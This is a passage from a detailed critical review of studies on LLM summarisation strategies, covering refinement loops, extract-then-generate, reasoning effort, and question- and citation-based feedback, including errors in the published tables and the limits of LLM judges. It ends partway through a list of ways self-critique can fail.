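Researchers use both refinement and extraction to make summaries more accurate, but they rarely test the two on the same documents. Yuan and Zhang did, using GPT-4.1 to compare direct summaries with eight other prompting strategies, including a critique-and-refine loop and extract-then-generate. They concluded that such strategies often bring summaries closer to human-written references but may make them less faithful. However, the tables supporting this conclusion have serious errors, and most of refinement's apparent loss of faithfulness comes from one dataset.

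### Eight strategies and eight datasets

Yuan and Zhang sampled 100 documents from each of eight datasets: CNN/DM news articles, SAMSum chat dialogues, Reddit posts, WikiHow instructions, scientific papers, Multi-News (groups of articles about one story), BookSum (parts of novels) and SciGen (tables that the model has to describe in words). Average length ranged from about 100 tokens for the dialogues to 6,500 for the papers. GPT-4.1 summarised each document directly and with these strategies:

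| Strategy | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Identifies the main people, dates, events and outcomes, then writes |
| Cited summary | Writes a summary and lists up to three supporting source sentences for each of its sentences |
| Extract-then-generate | Selects source sentences, then writes a summary guided by them |
| Question-guided | Writes questions about the document, answers them, then writes a summary from the answers |
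| Decomposition | Splits the document into parts, summarises each part and merges the results |
| Plan-then-write | Plans the content, style and length, then writes |
| Refinement | Drafts, criticises and revises |
| Best of three (the paper's "self-consistency") | Writes three direct summaries, then scores them and picks one |

The chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to identify the main points without writing them down. GPT-4.1 has no hidden reasoning, so this is effectively a direct summary with a longer prompt. OpenAI's reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 also summarised the documents with the direct prompt.

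The refinement loop follows SummIt's. The model drafts a summary with the direct prompt, scores it from 1 to 5, suggests edits with evidence for each, and revises it. It stops when it gives the summary a 5 and suggests no more edits, or after a maximum number of rounds. The paper gives neither the maximum nor the typical number of rounds.

A useful change from SummIt is that the model must ignore any suggestion that would introduce a hallucination. In SummIt's Welsh hospitals example, this rule would have let the model refuse the request to add an effect on patients. As in SummIt, the critique prompt includes no instruction to check each claim against the source.

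In the extract-then-generate strategy, the model first copies the most important sentences from the document. How many it copies depends on the document's length, from at most three for a very short text to 14 for one with more than 60 sentences. In a second call, the model receives these sentences and the full document, and writes a summary in its own words. None of the strategies outputs an extractive summary, so the experiment does not compare refinement with copying alone.

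### The average scores

The table gives averages over the eight datasets. Each ROUGE score is the mean of three versions of the metric. The two-shot prompts contained two worked examples.

| Method | ROUGE, zero-shot | SummaC, zero-shot | AlignScore, zero-shot | ROUGE, two-shot | SummaC, two-shot | AlignScore, two-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19.24 | 34.13 | 72.18 | 21.63 | 35.27 | 57.58 |
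| Refined | 19.77 | 31.65 | 60.13 | 21.58 | 31.10 | 59.51 |
| Extract-then-generate | 19.69 | 33.83 | 61.72 | 20.87 | 33.11 | 59.51 |
| Best of three | 19.89 | 30.96 | 60.03 | 21.03 | 31.44 | 58.22 |
| GPT-5, direct | 16.99 | 34.50 | 72.86 | 18.40 | 35.92 | 70.04 |

Without worked examples, refined summaries scored half a point higher than direct summaries on ROUGE, but 2.5 points lower on SummaC and 12 points lower on AlignScore. Extract-then-generate gained almost as much on ROUGE and lost little on SummaC, but its AlignScore was also more than ten points lower.

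With two worked examples, the small gain in ROUGE disappeared and refinement had the higher AlignScore. This was because the score for direct summaries fell by almost 15 points, a surprisingly large effect for two examples, while the score for refined summaries did not improve. Direct summaries still scored about four points higher on SummaC, so the two faithfulness metrics gave opposite rankings.

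Differences in copying probably do not explain these results. On the paper's measure of how far a summary departs from the source's wording, direct summaries scored 61.3%, refined ones 60.0% and extract-then-generate summaries 61.5%.

### Errors in the faithfulness tables

Refinement seems to have failed completely on news. In the zero-shot table, direct summaries of CNN/DM articles have an AlignScore of 83.49 and refined ones 8.53. A score that low would mean that the articles supported almost nothing in the refined summaries.

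The rows of this table probably list the datasets in different orders. Eight of the 12 rows, including those for direct and refined summaries, make sense only if the scores are in alphabetical order by dataset, starting with the scientific papers. In that order, each of the refined row's AlignScores is within 11 points of its two-shot counterpart, whereas under the printed headings they differ by up to 54 points. According to the paper, AlignScore approaches 98 to 100% on SciGen for all methods. The zero-shot scores printed under SciGen go as low as 76.49, but with the datasets in alphabetical order, the SciGen scores range from 95.93 to 99.45.

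The December 2025 preprint by Yuan and Zhang and the version published in July 2026 have the same faithfulness tables, so publication did not correct the problem. The tables also contain other errors. All 16 scores in the chain-of-thought row are identical in the zero-shot and two-shot tables, although the ROUGE scores differ. The two-shot row for o1 repeats the chain-of-thought scores on three datasets.

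Here are the zero-shot AlignScores with the datasets in what is probably the right order:

| Dataset | Direct | Best of three | Refined | Extract-then-generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 45.56 | 40.43 | 40.04 | 43.24 |
| SAMSum | 86.84 | 88.77 | 89.57 | 90.14 |
| Reddit | 56.25 | 53.12 | 54.72 | 53.41 |
| WikiHow | 93.78 | 88.79 | 85.05 | 88.49 |
| Scientific papers | 83.49 | 6.39 | 8.53 | 12.12 |
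| Multi-News | 40.70 | 39.73 | 37.58 | 42.19 |
| BookSum | 72.44 | 67.06 | 69.23 | 68.04 |
| SciGen | 98.38 | 95.93 | 98.30 | 97.13 |
| Average without the papers | 70.6 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 68.9 |

Reordering a row does not change its average, so the averages in the earlier table are still correct, apart from small arithmetic errors. For example, the refined row averages 60.38, not 60.13. But the scientific papers account for about 9.4 points of the 12-point gap between direct and refined summaries, and without them the gap is 2.8 points.

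The gap on the scientific papers is almost certainly not an effect of refinement, because best-of-three summaries show it too. For these, the model writes three summaries with the direct prompt and picks one, so they should score about the same as direct summaries. Yet they scored 6.39, while direct summaries scored 83.49. Two PhD students who rated some of the summaries of the papers gave direct summaries 4.15 out of 5 for faithfulness and best-of-three summaries 4.20. The direct summaries of the papers were also about 40% longer than the best-of-three summaries, which suggests that something else differed between the runs.

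Best of three is also a useful control for the other datasets. Without the scientific papers, it had an AlignScore of 67.7 and refinement had 67.8. Over all eight datasets, refinement was 0.7 points ahead of best of three on SummaC and 0.1 behind on ROUGE. So even the remaining 2.8-point gap may have little to do with criticism and revision. But nothing here suggests that refinement made the summaries more faithful, and on SummaC the refined summaries scored below the direct ones on all eight datasets.

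The scientific papers also exaggerate the evidence for Yuan and Zhang's broader claim of a trade-off between quality and faithfulness. They base this claim partly on a correlation of −0.685 between BERTScore and AlignScore across the 12 systems. Without the scientific papers, the correlation is only about −0.3, which could easily be chance with 12 systems.

The ordering error seems to have affected the paper's practical advice too. Its guide recommends GPT-5 for faithful zero-shot summaries of CNN/DM articles. But in the corrected order, GPT-4.1's direct summaries score highest on that dataset on both faithfulness metrics, and GPT-5's AlignScore is ten points lower.

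### Human ratings and a generous judge

The two students rated five of the 12 systems on the scientific papers, SciGen and WikiHow. They did not rate the refined summaries, so the paper's only evidence on refinement comes from automatic scores. Each cell in the next table gives the human rating followed by the LLM judge's score, both out of 5.

| System | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
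| Direct | 4.22 / 4.97 | 3.82 / 4.93 | 4.03 / 4.57 |
| Best of three | 4.27 / 4.99 | 3.72 / 4.93 | 4.20 / 4.69 |
| Decomposition | 4.22 / 4.98 | 3.83 / 4.95 | 3.77 / 4.07 |
| Extract-then-generate | 3.98 / 4.99 | 2.77 / 4.68 | 4.42 / 4.85 |
| GPT-5, direct | 4.42 / 4.96 | 4.48 / 4.83 | 3.17 / 4.40 |

Extract-then-generate scored more than a point lower than direct summaries for coverage, the clearest disadvantage the students found for any strategy. It also scored lower for faithfulness, which extraction is supposed to protect. GPT-5 had the best ratings for faithfulness and coverage and the worst for conciseness. Its summaries averaged 36% of the source's length, compared with 29% for GPT-4.1's direct summaries.

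The judge gave every system almost full marks for faithfulness. It rated extract-then-generate slightly above GPT-5, while the students rated GPT-5 clearly higher. The judge's averages cover all eight datasets and the students' only three, but the judge's faithfulness scores on those three were just as high. It gave refined summaries 4.99 for faithfulness and direct ones 4.97. With scores this close to the maximum, the judge could hardly have detected an improvement.

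Such lenient evaluation could also end a refinement loop too early. This cannot have happened every time in Yuan and Zhang's loop, because the refined summaries were on average about 10% longer than the direct ones.

Other studies suggest that judges do better when they answer narrow questions. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a judge based on GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about whether summaries of 522 customer support cases covered the customer's issue, included what the support agent had promised, and were true to the conversation. On almost every measure, its answers matched an expert auditor's more closely than human annotators' answers did.

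*Averaging Bias* (2026) had language-model judges label individual sentences as faithful or unfaithful, then compared the labels with a person's on 492 sentences. Labels from the open model Qwen3-32B differed from the person's on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and those from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B differed on up to 29%. Unlike a score of 4.97 for the whole summary, sentence labels also show a reviser where the problem is.

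A language model's judgements can be inaccurate even when the question is yes-or-no. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Llama 3.1's judgements of factual consistency had a balanced accuracy of 59.1% against human labels. Taking the majority of three runs raised this only to 61.4%. Newer and larger models generally did better, but results varied greatly between datasets.

A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans rated the summaries. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with both groups of people who had rated the 1,600 SummEval summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers' average ratings were reliable, so random noise does not explain the difference, and the two groups apparently valued different things.

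### Cutting vegetables

Yuan and Zhang illustrate the errors with a WikiHow article on cutting vegetables into juliennes, or thin sticks. The article recommends pieces two to three inches long for cooking but allows longer ones for eating raw. It then explains how to stack the slices and cut them into sticks 1/16 to 1/8 inch thick.

The direct summary kept all of this. The decomposition summary gave two to three inches as the length for all juliennes, probably because the model dropped the condition when it merged its summaries of the parts. The extract-then-generate summary left out the stacking and the thickness, so readers learn that the sticks should be uniform but not how to cut them. The model had the whole article in the second call and could have restored the missing step, but it seems to have relied on the sentences it had selected.

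The direct summary has a small error that the paper does not mention. According to the article, vegetables "don't need to be washed with soap", but the summary turns this into an instruction not to use soap. The best-of-three and GPT-5 summaries make a similar change. Like the decomposition summary, the human-written reference gives the length as two to three inches and omits the exception for raw vegetables. ROUGE would therefore reward this omission, even though Yuan and Zhang criticise it.

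The paper does not include a refined summary of this article. A critic looking for omissions should detect that the summary leaves out the cutting step. Detecting the change about soap would require comparing the summary with the article claim by claim, and the loop's prompt did not include that instruction.

### More reasoning is not reliably better

A reasoning model may already draft and revise in its hidden text, so more reasoning might replace an explicit loop. Yuan and Zhang varied GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high on WikiHow, the scientific papers and SciGen. As effort increased, AlignScore fell clearly and SummaC fell slightly, while ROUGE and BERTScore hardly changed. They interpret this as overthinking, in which the model fills gaps in the source instead of compressing it. The main comparison used medium effort, so GPT-5 might have scored higher for faithfulness at a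 lower setting.

The published version adds a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking budgets of 0, 256 and 1,024 tokens, and the results are less clear. AlignScore was highest with the middle budget on all three datasets tested. On the scientific papers, it rose from 87.8 with no thinking to 97.6, then fell to 74.7 with the largest budget. But SummaC for those papers was highest with the largest budget, at 53.2 compared with 48.3 for no thinking. The summaries of scientific papers written with the most reasoning were therefore the least faithful by AlignScore but the most faithful by SummaC.

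These tests suggest that extra reasoning does not reliably improve a summary. The evidence that it makes summaries worse is weaker, because it depends mainly on AlignScore, which gave strange results on the scientific papers in the main comparison. The tests also do not show whether the models used the extra reasoning to criticise a draft, plan the summary or reread the source.

GPT-5's good human ratings also aren't clear evidence that reasoning improves summaries, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in much more than its hidden reasoning. It also wrote longer summaries, and in the vegetable example it used a bulleted list although the prompt prohibited lists.

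### Recent models against human writers

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues had people judge the revised summaries from newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The models summarised Chinese web novels, scientific papers for a general audience, groups of news articles, scientific talks and European Union laws in 24 languages.

For each of 1,820 sources, three crowd workers saw six summaries in random order, one by a person and one by each model. They did not know that a person had written one of them. They rated each summary's informativeness (similar to coverage), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked the six overall. To qualify, candidates had to agree with experts' ratings on 20 practice samples, and only 167 of 787 passed.

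The human-written summaries ranked higher in 66 to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. They scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but readers found GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries more coherent. Refinement should therefore aim to improve the content of the models' summaries rather than their style.

Liu and colleagues tested self-correction on 120 sources, 24 from each dataset. Each model first wrote a draft. In a second call, the same model received the source and the draft, with instructions to identify factual inaccuracies, missing key claims and unjustified statements, and then revise, so the critique and revision were part of the same reply. Unlike the critique prompt in Yuan and Zhang's loop, these instructions explicitly covered factual errors.

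The next table gives the share of comparisons won by the human-written summaries, averaged over the five models. **A lower number is better for the models.**

| Prompt | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence instruction | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Detailed prompt (the baseline) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Detailed prompt, listing key claims first | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
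| Detailed prompt, then self-correction | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

With self-correction, the models did better against humans on faithfulness, where the human win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.64, and slightly better on informativeness. They did worse on coherence and conciseness, where the human win rates rose by 0.02 and 0.07. This pattern is plausible for a revision that corrects claims and adds missing ones, because the additions make the text longer and can interrupt its flow.

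The scores are win rates for the human summaries, so a lower informativeness score after self-correction means that the models' summaries did better on informativeness. Liu and colleagues seem to read the scores the other way round. They write that self-correction "reduces both faithfulness (0.64) and informativeness (0.69)", and suggest that the models dropped uncertain content, sometimes reducing coverage. The scores don't indicate that coverage suffered.

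The gain of 0.04 in faithfulness may be due to chance. The paper gives no margins of error for this test, but if all 600 comparisons in each condition (120 sources and five models) were independent, the standard error of the difference would be almost 0.03. Changing only the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, moved the human win rate for coherence by as much as 0.03, so the change of 0.02 after self-correction is too small to interpret. The loss of conciseness is more convincing.

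Better single-pass prompts did at least as well as self-correction. Replacing the one-sentence instruction with the detailed prompt lowered the win rate of human-written summaries on faithfulness by 0.06 and improved the models' results on the other three qualities. Having the model list three to five key claims with their evidence before writing gave most of self-correction's gain in faithfulness and a larger gain in informativeness, in one call that required reading the source only once. The test did not include refinement without feedback as a control.

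### What counts as the human standard

The human summaries in the self-correction test came from public datasets, so the models may have seen some of them in training. To check whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues had 81 crowd workers write new summaries of 120 sources without AI tools, with up to two hours for each. With the new summaries, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five datasets. For the scientific papers, the faithfulness lead rose from 0.37 to 0.45 points on the five-point scale. The self-corrected summaries would probably have won even fewer faithfulness comparisons against these new ones.

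The models' disadvantage also seems to grow with source length. When Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers into three groups by length, LLM judges rated the human summaries 0.26 points higher on faithfulness for the shortest papers and 0.57 points higher for the longest. The gap in informativeness grew from 0.18 to 0.54. Refinement may therefore have the most room to improve summaries of long documents, but the self-correction results are not broken down by length.

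People also add true information that is not in the source. When four automatic fact-checking methods could use only the source, human summaries of scientific papers scored 0.689, compared with an average of 0.741 for the models. When the methods could also use evidence from the web, the human summaries scored higher than the models'. Writers explaining research to the public often add background, which counts as an error under the strict definition of faithfulness. A critic instructed to remove everything the source does not support would remove this background along with any invented claims.

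Liu and colleagues also used all five models as judges, and the results show how far a model can overrate the faithfulness of its own summaries. When no model judged its own work, human summaries scored 0.49 points higher than Claude's on faithfulness. Including Claude's scores for its own summaries reduced the gap to 0.26. Claude was only one of five judges, so to move the average that far it must have rated its own summaries, relative to the human ones, over a point higher than the other judges did.

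Averaged over the five models, including the self-judgements reduced the human lead most on faithfulness, by about 0.14 points, compared with 0.08 or less on each of the other qualities. This is a problem for self-critique, since faithfulness is the quality that the models most needed to improve. The paper describes the bias as most visible in coherence and conciseness because some of the human leads there turned into deficits, but those leads were small to begin with.

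Each of the five models also wrote an abstract of Liu and colleagues' own paper, which none of them could have seen in training. Liu and colleagues found eight errors in the five abstracts. GPT-5.4 named Claude as the model closest to human writers, but the paper reports that it was GPT-5.4. Claude gave the wrong statistic for agreement between annotators and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. Gemini changed the name of a fact-checking method from FaStFact to FactCheck. These errors are easy to confirm once someone points to the right sentence in the paper, but the abstracts read smoothly and readers can't tell from them where to look.

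## Refinement steered by scores, questions and citations

A model can usually fix an error once something directs it to the right sentence, so several recent systems try to make the critique more precise. LLM-ReSum, which Nguyen and colleagues released in April 2026, gives the reviser the reasons for low scores on particular qualities. LongSumEval gives the reviser questions the summary failed, and RAAC checks summaries against the sources they cite.

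### How LLM-ReSum decides what to revise

LLM-ReSum starts with a direct summary. An evaluator rates it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity, accuracy (faithfulness) and coverage, and gives a reason for each score. The evaluator can be one language model or several whose scores are combined. If every score is at least 4, the loop ends and the user gets the first draft unchanged. Otherwise, the reviser receives the source, the draft, the reasons for the low scores and an instruction to write a concise revision that would score at least 4 on every quality.

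The loop stops after three rounds. If no version has passed by then, the system returns the one with the highest minimum score. Suppose one version scores 5 for clarity, 5 for coverage and 2 for accuracy, and another scores 3, 4 and 3. The first has the higher average, but the system returns the second because its lowest score is 3 rather than 2. This rule is sensible for summaries because good writing doesn't make up for false statements.

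Both features should limit over-correction. Good drafts are never revised, and an earlier version can be chosen over a bad late revision, whereas Self-Refine always returns the last draft. But both depend on the evaluator. In SummIt's example about Welsh hospitals, the evaluator praised the invented material, so choosing the highest-scoring version would probably not have helped.

### Large gains for very few summaries

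Nguyen and colleagues report the evaluator's scores for all summaries and for those with an initial score below 4. The table shows the averages before and after refinement.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, low scorers | Coverage, all | Coverage, low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN news | 4.49 → 4.51 | 3.20 → 4.25 | 4.14 → 4.16 | 3.30 → 4.20 |
| Daily Mail news | 4.52 → 4.52 | 3.83 → 4.17 | 4.22 → 4.23 | 3.00 → 4.17 |
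| arXiv papers | 4.72 → 4.72 | 4.00 → 4.50 | 4.41 → 4.41 | 4.00 → 4.50 |
| PubMed papers | 4.59 → 4.59 | 3.00 → 4.00 | 4.22 → 4.22 | 3.33 → 4.00 |
| Patents | 4.09 → 4.10 | 3.00 → 4.00 | 4.07 → 4.07 | 3.67 → 4.00 |

Low-scoring summaries gained up to 33% in accuracy and 39% in coverage, but across all summaries, no quality improved by more than 0.5% on any dataset. A 33% gain in accuracy is a rise in score from 3 to 4, so the percentages make the gains sound larger than they are.

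The CNN figures give a rough idea of how many summaries the loop changed. Accuracy rose by 0.02 points on average over all summaries and by 1.05 points among the low scorers. If the other summaries stayed the same, as the design implies, the share of low scorers is:

0.02 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.019, or about 2%

The coverage figures give nearly the same answer (0.02 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 2.2%).

The low-scoring groups may also have been very small. The averages for CNN's low scorers are all multiples of 0.05, as they would be if 20 summaries had each received a whole-number score. Whole-number scores would also fit the averages for groups of six summaries from Daily Mail, three each from PubMed and patents, and two from arXiv. The groups could be larger, but the 33% gains in accuracy may come from three summaries per dataset.

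### How low scorers can improve on paper

Some of the gain would appear even if revision did nothing useful. An evaluator might score 100 summaries that all deserve a 4 for accuracy and mistakenly give ten of them a 3. The loop selects those ten and rewords them without making them more accurate. If the evaluator makes mistakes at the same rate as before, nine of the ten now score 4, and their average rises from 3.0 to 3.9. After two more rounds, practically all ten will have scored 4, for a reported gain of 33%.

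This is regression to the mean. A group of summaries chosen for their low scores includes some that are bad and some that scored low by chance, and the latter tend to score higher the next time. Nguyen and colleagues ran their evaluators with almost no randomness, so an unchanged summary would get the same score twice. But a revision changes the wording, which alone can change the score.

As in SummIt, the stopping rule also favours high final scores, which helps explain why the low scorers' final averages are all 4 or higher. The evaluator's self-bias could raise them further. A fairer test would have a different evaluator, or people, score the low scorers before and after refinement, and would include a control group of low scorers that a model had only reworded.

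### What people preferred

Nguyen and colleagues asked people to compare first drafts with refined summaries. They sampled 30 documents each from news, scientific papers and patents. The annotators saw the two summaries in each pair in random order, without knowing which was which, and had to justify their choices in writing.

| Quality | Preferred the refined summary |
|---|---|
| Overall | 89% |
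| Coverage | 97% |
| Accuracy | 62% |
| Clarity | 46% |

Annotators could rate a pair as equal, so the clarity result does not mean that most of them preferred the draft. As in Self-Refine, adding content seems to have been easier than finding errors. If the refined summaries were longer, as in several earlier experiments, length could explain part of the preference for their coverage. The test also lacked a control in which summaries were refined without feedback.

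These results are hard to reconcile with the automatic scores. If only about 2% of first drafts scored below 4, then roughly two of the 90 pairs would have contained a revision and the other 88 would have been identical, so people could not have preferred the refined version 89% of the time. Either the drafts in this test fell below the threshold far more often, or the system revised them regardless of their scores. Either way, the 89% figure is weak evidence about a loop that leaves most drafts unchanged.

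The paper is also inconsistent about how many annotators there were. Its description of the method lists three graduate students, each with 89 valid evaluations, but its results mention 29 annotators. The difference matters because the preferences of three people are a much weaker guide to what other readers would want than the preferences of 29.

### Documents of 27,000 "words"

LLM-ReSum's evaluators did worst on long documents, but those documents were probably shorter than the paper states. It gives average lengths of 27,631 words for the government reports and 2,658 words for their summaries. The summaries came from *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, in which Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) limited every system's output to 512 tokens, far too few for 2,658 words. Wu, Iso and colleagues (2023) measured the same collection in *Less is More for Long Document Summary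 Evaluation by LLMs* and found averages of 8,553 tokens for the reports and 500 for the summaries.

The figures were probably counts of characters. That would also explain why the one-sentence XSum summaries, which normally have about 23 words, average 105 "words" in the same table. The government reports that the evaluators had trouble with would then average perhaps 5,000 to 6,500 words, about the length of a long magazine article.

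### Evaluators that lose track of long documents

Nguyen and colleagues compared the evaluators' scores with human ratings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of summarising systems that the two sets of ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. The values reported for the long documents are consistent with rankings of 12 systems.

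On SummEval's news summaries, a majority vote of three language models reached 0.84 for accuracy, compared with 0.65 for SummaC, the best conventional metric. On scientific papers, the vote reached only 0.40, compared with 0.70 for SummaC. The results were worse still for coverage of the government reports, where none of the combined evaluators exceeded 0.02 and the three models on their own scored −0.06, −0.14 and −0.31. The best conventional metric reached 0.58. However, one of the evaluators, the 32-billion-parameter model Linkbricks V6, reached 0.66 for accuracy on the same reports.

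GPT-4, a stronger model, had similar trouble when Wu and colleagues used it to rate the same summaries. Its relevance ratings had a correlation with human ratings of only 0.12 on the government reports, compared with 0.58 on the scientific papers. (These are ordinary correlations, so they are not directly comparable with τ.) The version of GPT-4 they used accepted only about 8,000 tokens, so they cut off the ends of longer documents. Koh and colleagues estimate that a system that reads only the first 8,000 tokens misses about 20% of the information needed for the human-written summary.

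The human ratings may also account for some of the disagreement. Koh and colleagues defined relevance as the share of the human-written summary's main ideas that a system's summary included. A language model given only the source has to infer which ideas those were. ROUGE compares the summary directly with the human-written one, which probably helps explain why ROUGE-1 reached 0.53 on the government reports in Wu and colleagues' test.

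GPT-4 did better when Wu and colleagues gave it only selected sentences from the source, such as those that shared the most words with the summary. On the government reports, the correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.36 for relevance and from 0.33 to 0.62 for consistency. These figures come from the best of many settings, chosen after the results were in, but shorter extracts generally helped, and extracts of about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens worked best. Wu and colleagues suggest that models overlook information in the middle of long texts.

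An unreliable evaluator does more harm in a refinement loop than an unreliable metric, because the system acts on the evaluator's scores. If the evaluator overrates a summary that omits the main finding, the system doesn't revise it. If it underrates a complete summary, the reviser tries to fix a nonexistent fault and may add trivial content or remove something important. The system then uses the same scores to choose which version the user gets. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that bad evaluations can lead to bad revisions, but they limit the problem to documents of more than about 27,000 words. Their evaluators already performed poorly on documents whose average length was that figure, which is probably a count of characters rather than words.

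The rankings are only indirect evidence about this, because an evaluator might be unable to rank 12 similar systems and still notice an obvious error in a single summary. With only 12 systems, even a value of 0.40 could be due to chance. All 12 were variants of BART and PEGASUS, older models whose mistakes may differ from those of current models.

### Turning failed questions into instructions

*LongSumEval*, a 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, replaces the scores out of 5 with questions and answers, using separate procedures for coverage and consistency.

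To measure coverage, a language model writes 6 to 12 questions about the document's key information. It then tries to answer them from the summary alone, and must reply "unanswerable" if the summary lacks the information. The coverage score is the share of questions it can answer. Each unanswered question goes into the revision prompt to show what information to add.

To measure consistency, the model works in the other direction. It writes four to ten questions about the summary's claims, answers them from the summary, and then answers them again from the document. A program gives each pair of answers a similarity score s between 0 and 1. With n questions, the consistency score is:

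consistency = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (s if s > 0.6, otherwise 0)

When the answers differ too much, the reviser receives the question together with the document's answer. For the faulty draft of the bridge story, the instruction might be:

> Question: How long will the repairs take?
> Correct answer: six weeks

This feedback is much better than "accuracy: 3 out of 5" because the reviser doesn't have to search the document. The prompt also includes an instruction to make only the changes needed for consistency.

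The weak point is how answers are compared. *LongSumEval* measured similarity by ROUGE-1 in its refinement tests. "Six months" and "six weeks" share one word of two and score 0.5, so the program flags the error. But if the model answers in full sentences, "Repairs will take six months" and "Repairs will take six weeks" share four words of five and score 0.8, so the program misses it. The program can also flag a correct answer. If the summary gives the reason for the closure as "cracks" and the document's answer is "cracks in two steel supports", the score is only 0.33.

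### Do questions work better than scores?

Both papers tested Linkbricks V6 against the same human ratings of long documents, so the two methods can be compared on the same model. The values are Kendall's τ.

| What people rated | Direct scores | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, accuracy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Scientific papers, coverage | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Government reports, accuracy | 0.66 | 0.12 |
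| Government reports, coverage | −0.14 | 0.52 |

Questions worked much better than direct scores for coverage, probably because checking for specific items is easier than judging overall completeness. For accuracy on the government reports, however, direct scores worked far better. A system could use questions to find omissions and another method to find errors, although rankings of 12 systems are weak evidence for a design decision.

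The results also vary with the number of questions. On the scientific papers, agreement with people on coverage was 0.67 with three to six questions, 0.39 with nine to 15 and 0.58 with 12 to 18. The variation looks more like noise than a sign that any particular number is best.

### LongSumEval's gains

In the refinement tests, coverage rose on all five datasets and consistency rose on four. The table gives the average for each measure across all summaries and across those that started with a low score on it (below 0.60 for coverage, below 0.73 for consistency).

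| Dataset | Coverage, all | Coverage, low scorers | Consistency, all | Consistency, low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.549 → 0.767 | 0.430 → 0.790 | 0.820 → 0.875 | 0.582 → 0.858 |
| CNN news | 0.632 → 0.737 | 0.445 → 0.740 | 0.757 → 0.807 | 0.561 → 0.762 |
| Daily Mail news | 0.644 → 0.701 | 0.459 → 0.752 | 0.785 → 0.786 | 0.566 → 0.766 |
| arXiv papers | 0.532 → 0.586 | 0.366 → 0.604 | 0.778 → 0.732 | 0.538 → 0.691 |
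| PubMed papers | 0.535 → 0.725 | 0.415 → 0.727 | 0.762 → 0.796 | 0.518 → 0.752 |

The paper emphasises the low-scoring summaries, whose coverage rose by up to 84% and consistency by up to 47%. Unlike LLM-ReSum, the method also produced sizeable gains in coverage across all summaries.

Those coverage gains are partly a result of the test's design. The reviser receives the questions that the summary failed, and the same model then scores the revision by generating questions about the same document. Because the model's output has almost no randomness, these are probably the same questions. The revised summary does contain more of the information the questions cover, but it may still lack information they don't cover. Three people who checked the questions found that 92% were about key information, but that only 60% of the sets covered everything a summary should address.

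The consistency results also show signs of regression to the mean. On the Daily Mail articles, the low scorers gained 0.200 while the average for all summaries rose by only 0.001. If both figures come from the same run, the other summaries must have lost almost as much in total as the low scorers gained. A noisy score would produce this pattern even if the revisions had no effect on consistency. Revision may instead have repaired the bad summaries and damaged the good ones, which would be a strong argument for revising selectively.

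On the arXiv papers, coverage rose by 10% and consistency fell by 6%. The researchers suggest that a model searching a long document for more content picks up loosely related material and misuses it. Koh and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in older systems. When they gave these systems source sentences selected to match the human-written summary, their summaries were more relevant but often less factual.

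The order of the revisions may have made this worse. The loop sends only the unanswered questions until coverage passes its threshold, and then turns to consistency. A summary with low coverage may therefore gain new claims but run out of rounds before its old ones are corrected. In their discussion, the researchers recommend fixing consistency before coverage and revising only summaries that score below a threshold.

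For *LongSumEval*, people checked the questions and answers but did not rate the refined summaries, so all the evidence that it improves summaries comes from the same evaluator that produced the feedback. LLM-ReSum does have a human comparison, though that comparison has problems.

### Checking a summary against its citations

RAAC gets its feedback by checking a summary against the sources it cites. Such a checker can compare each claim with the passage cited for it instead of searching the whole document. If the bridge summary cites the third sentence of the news item for "Repairs will take six months", the checker need only read nine words to find the error. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged consistency better from a short, relevant extract than from the full text, which is a reason to expect citations to help on long documents.

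A claim can fail a check for different reasons, and each calls for a different revision. If the claim is false, the reviser should correct it. If it is true but cites the wrong passage, only the citation needs to change. The cited passage may also support only part of the claim. For example, a summary might cite the source's third sentence for both the cost of repairs and who will pay for them, when the payer, the county's road budget, is named in the fourth. The reviser should then add a citation to the fourth sentence. A loop that deletes every failed claim would lose correct information in the last two cases.

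Citations can also make a false claim look supported. For example, a summary of the article about the Busby sisters could repeat the mistaken claim from early news reports, cite the sentence about those reports and pass a careless check. The checker would need to read the surrounding text to catch the error, which loses some of the advantage of citing a short passage.

Like other checks of faithfulness alone, a citation check cannot find omissions. If a summary of the bridge story never mentions the buses, finding that omission would require something like *LongSumEval*'s questions about the document.

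## How self-critique can reinforce errors

More precise feedback helps only when it is correct. If the critique is wrong, repeated critique and revision can leave the summary no more accurate, or make it less accurate, even as the score the model gives it rises.

### Four ways to fail

The faulty draft about the Old Mill Bridge gives six months for the repairs instead of six weeks. A loop could mishandle it in any of these ways:

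- The critic misses the error. It asks only for the bus diversion, so "six months" survives until at least the next round.
- The critic approves the error by writing that the repair details match the source. This is worse than silence, because the reviser now has a reason to keep the phrase and the loop may end.
- The critic flags something correct. It objects to the £400,000, and the reviser changes or deletes the figure.
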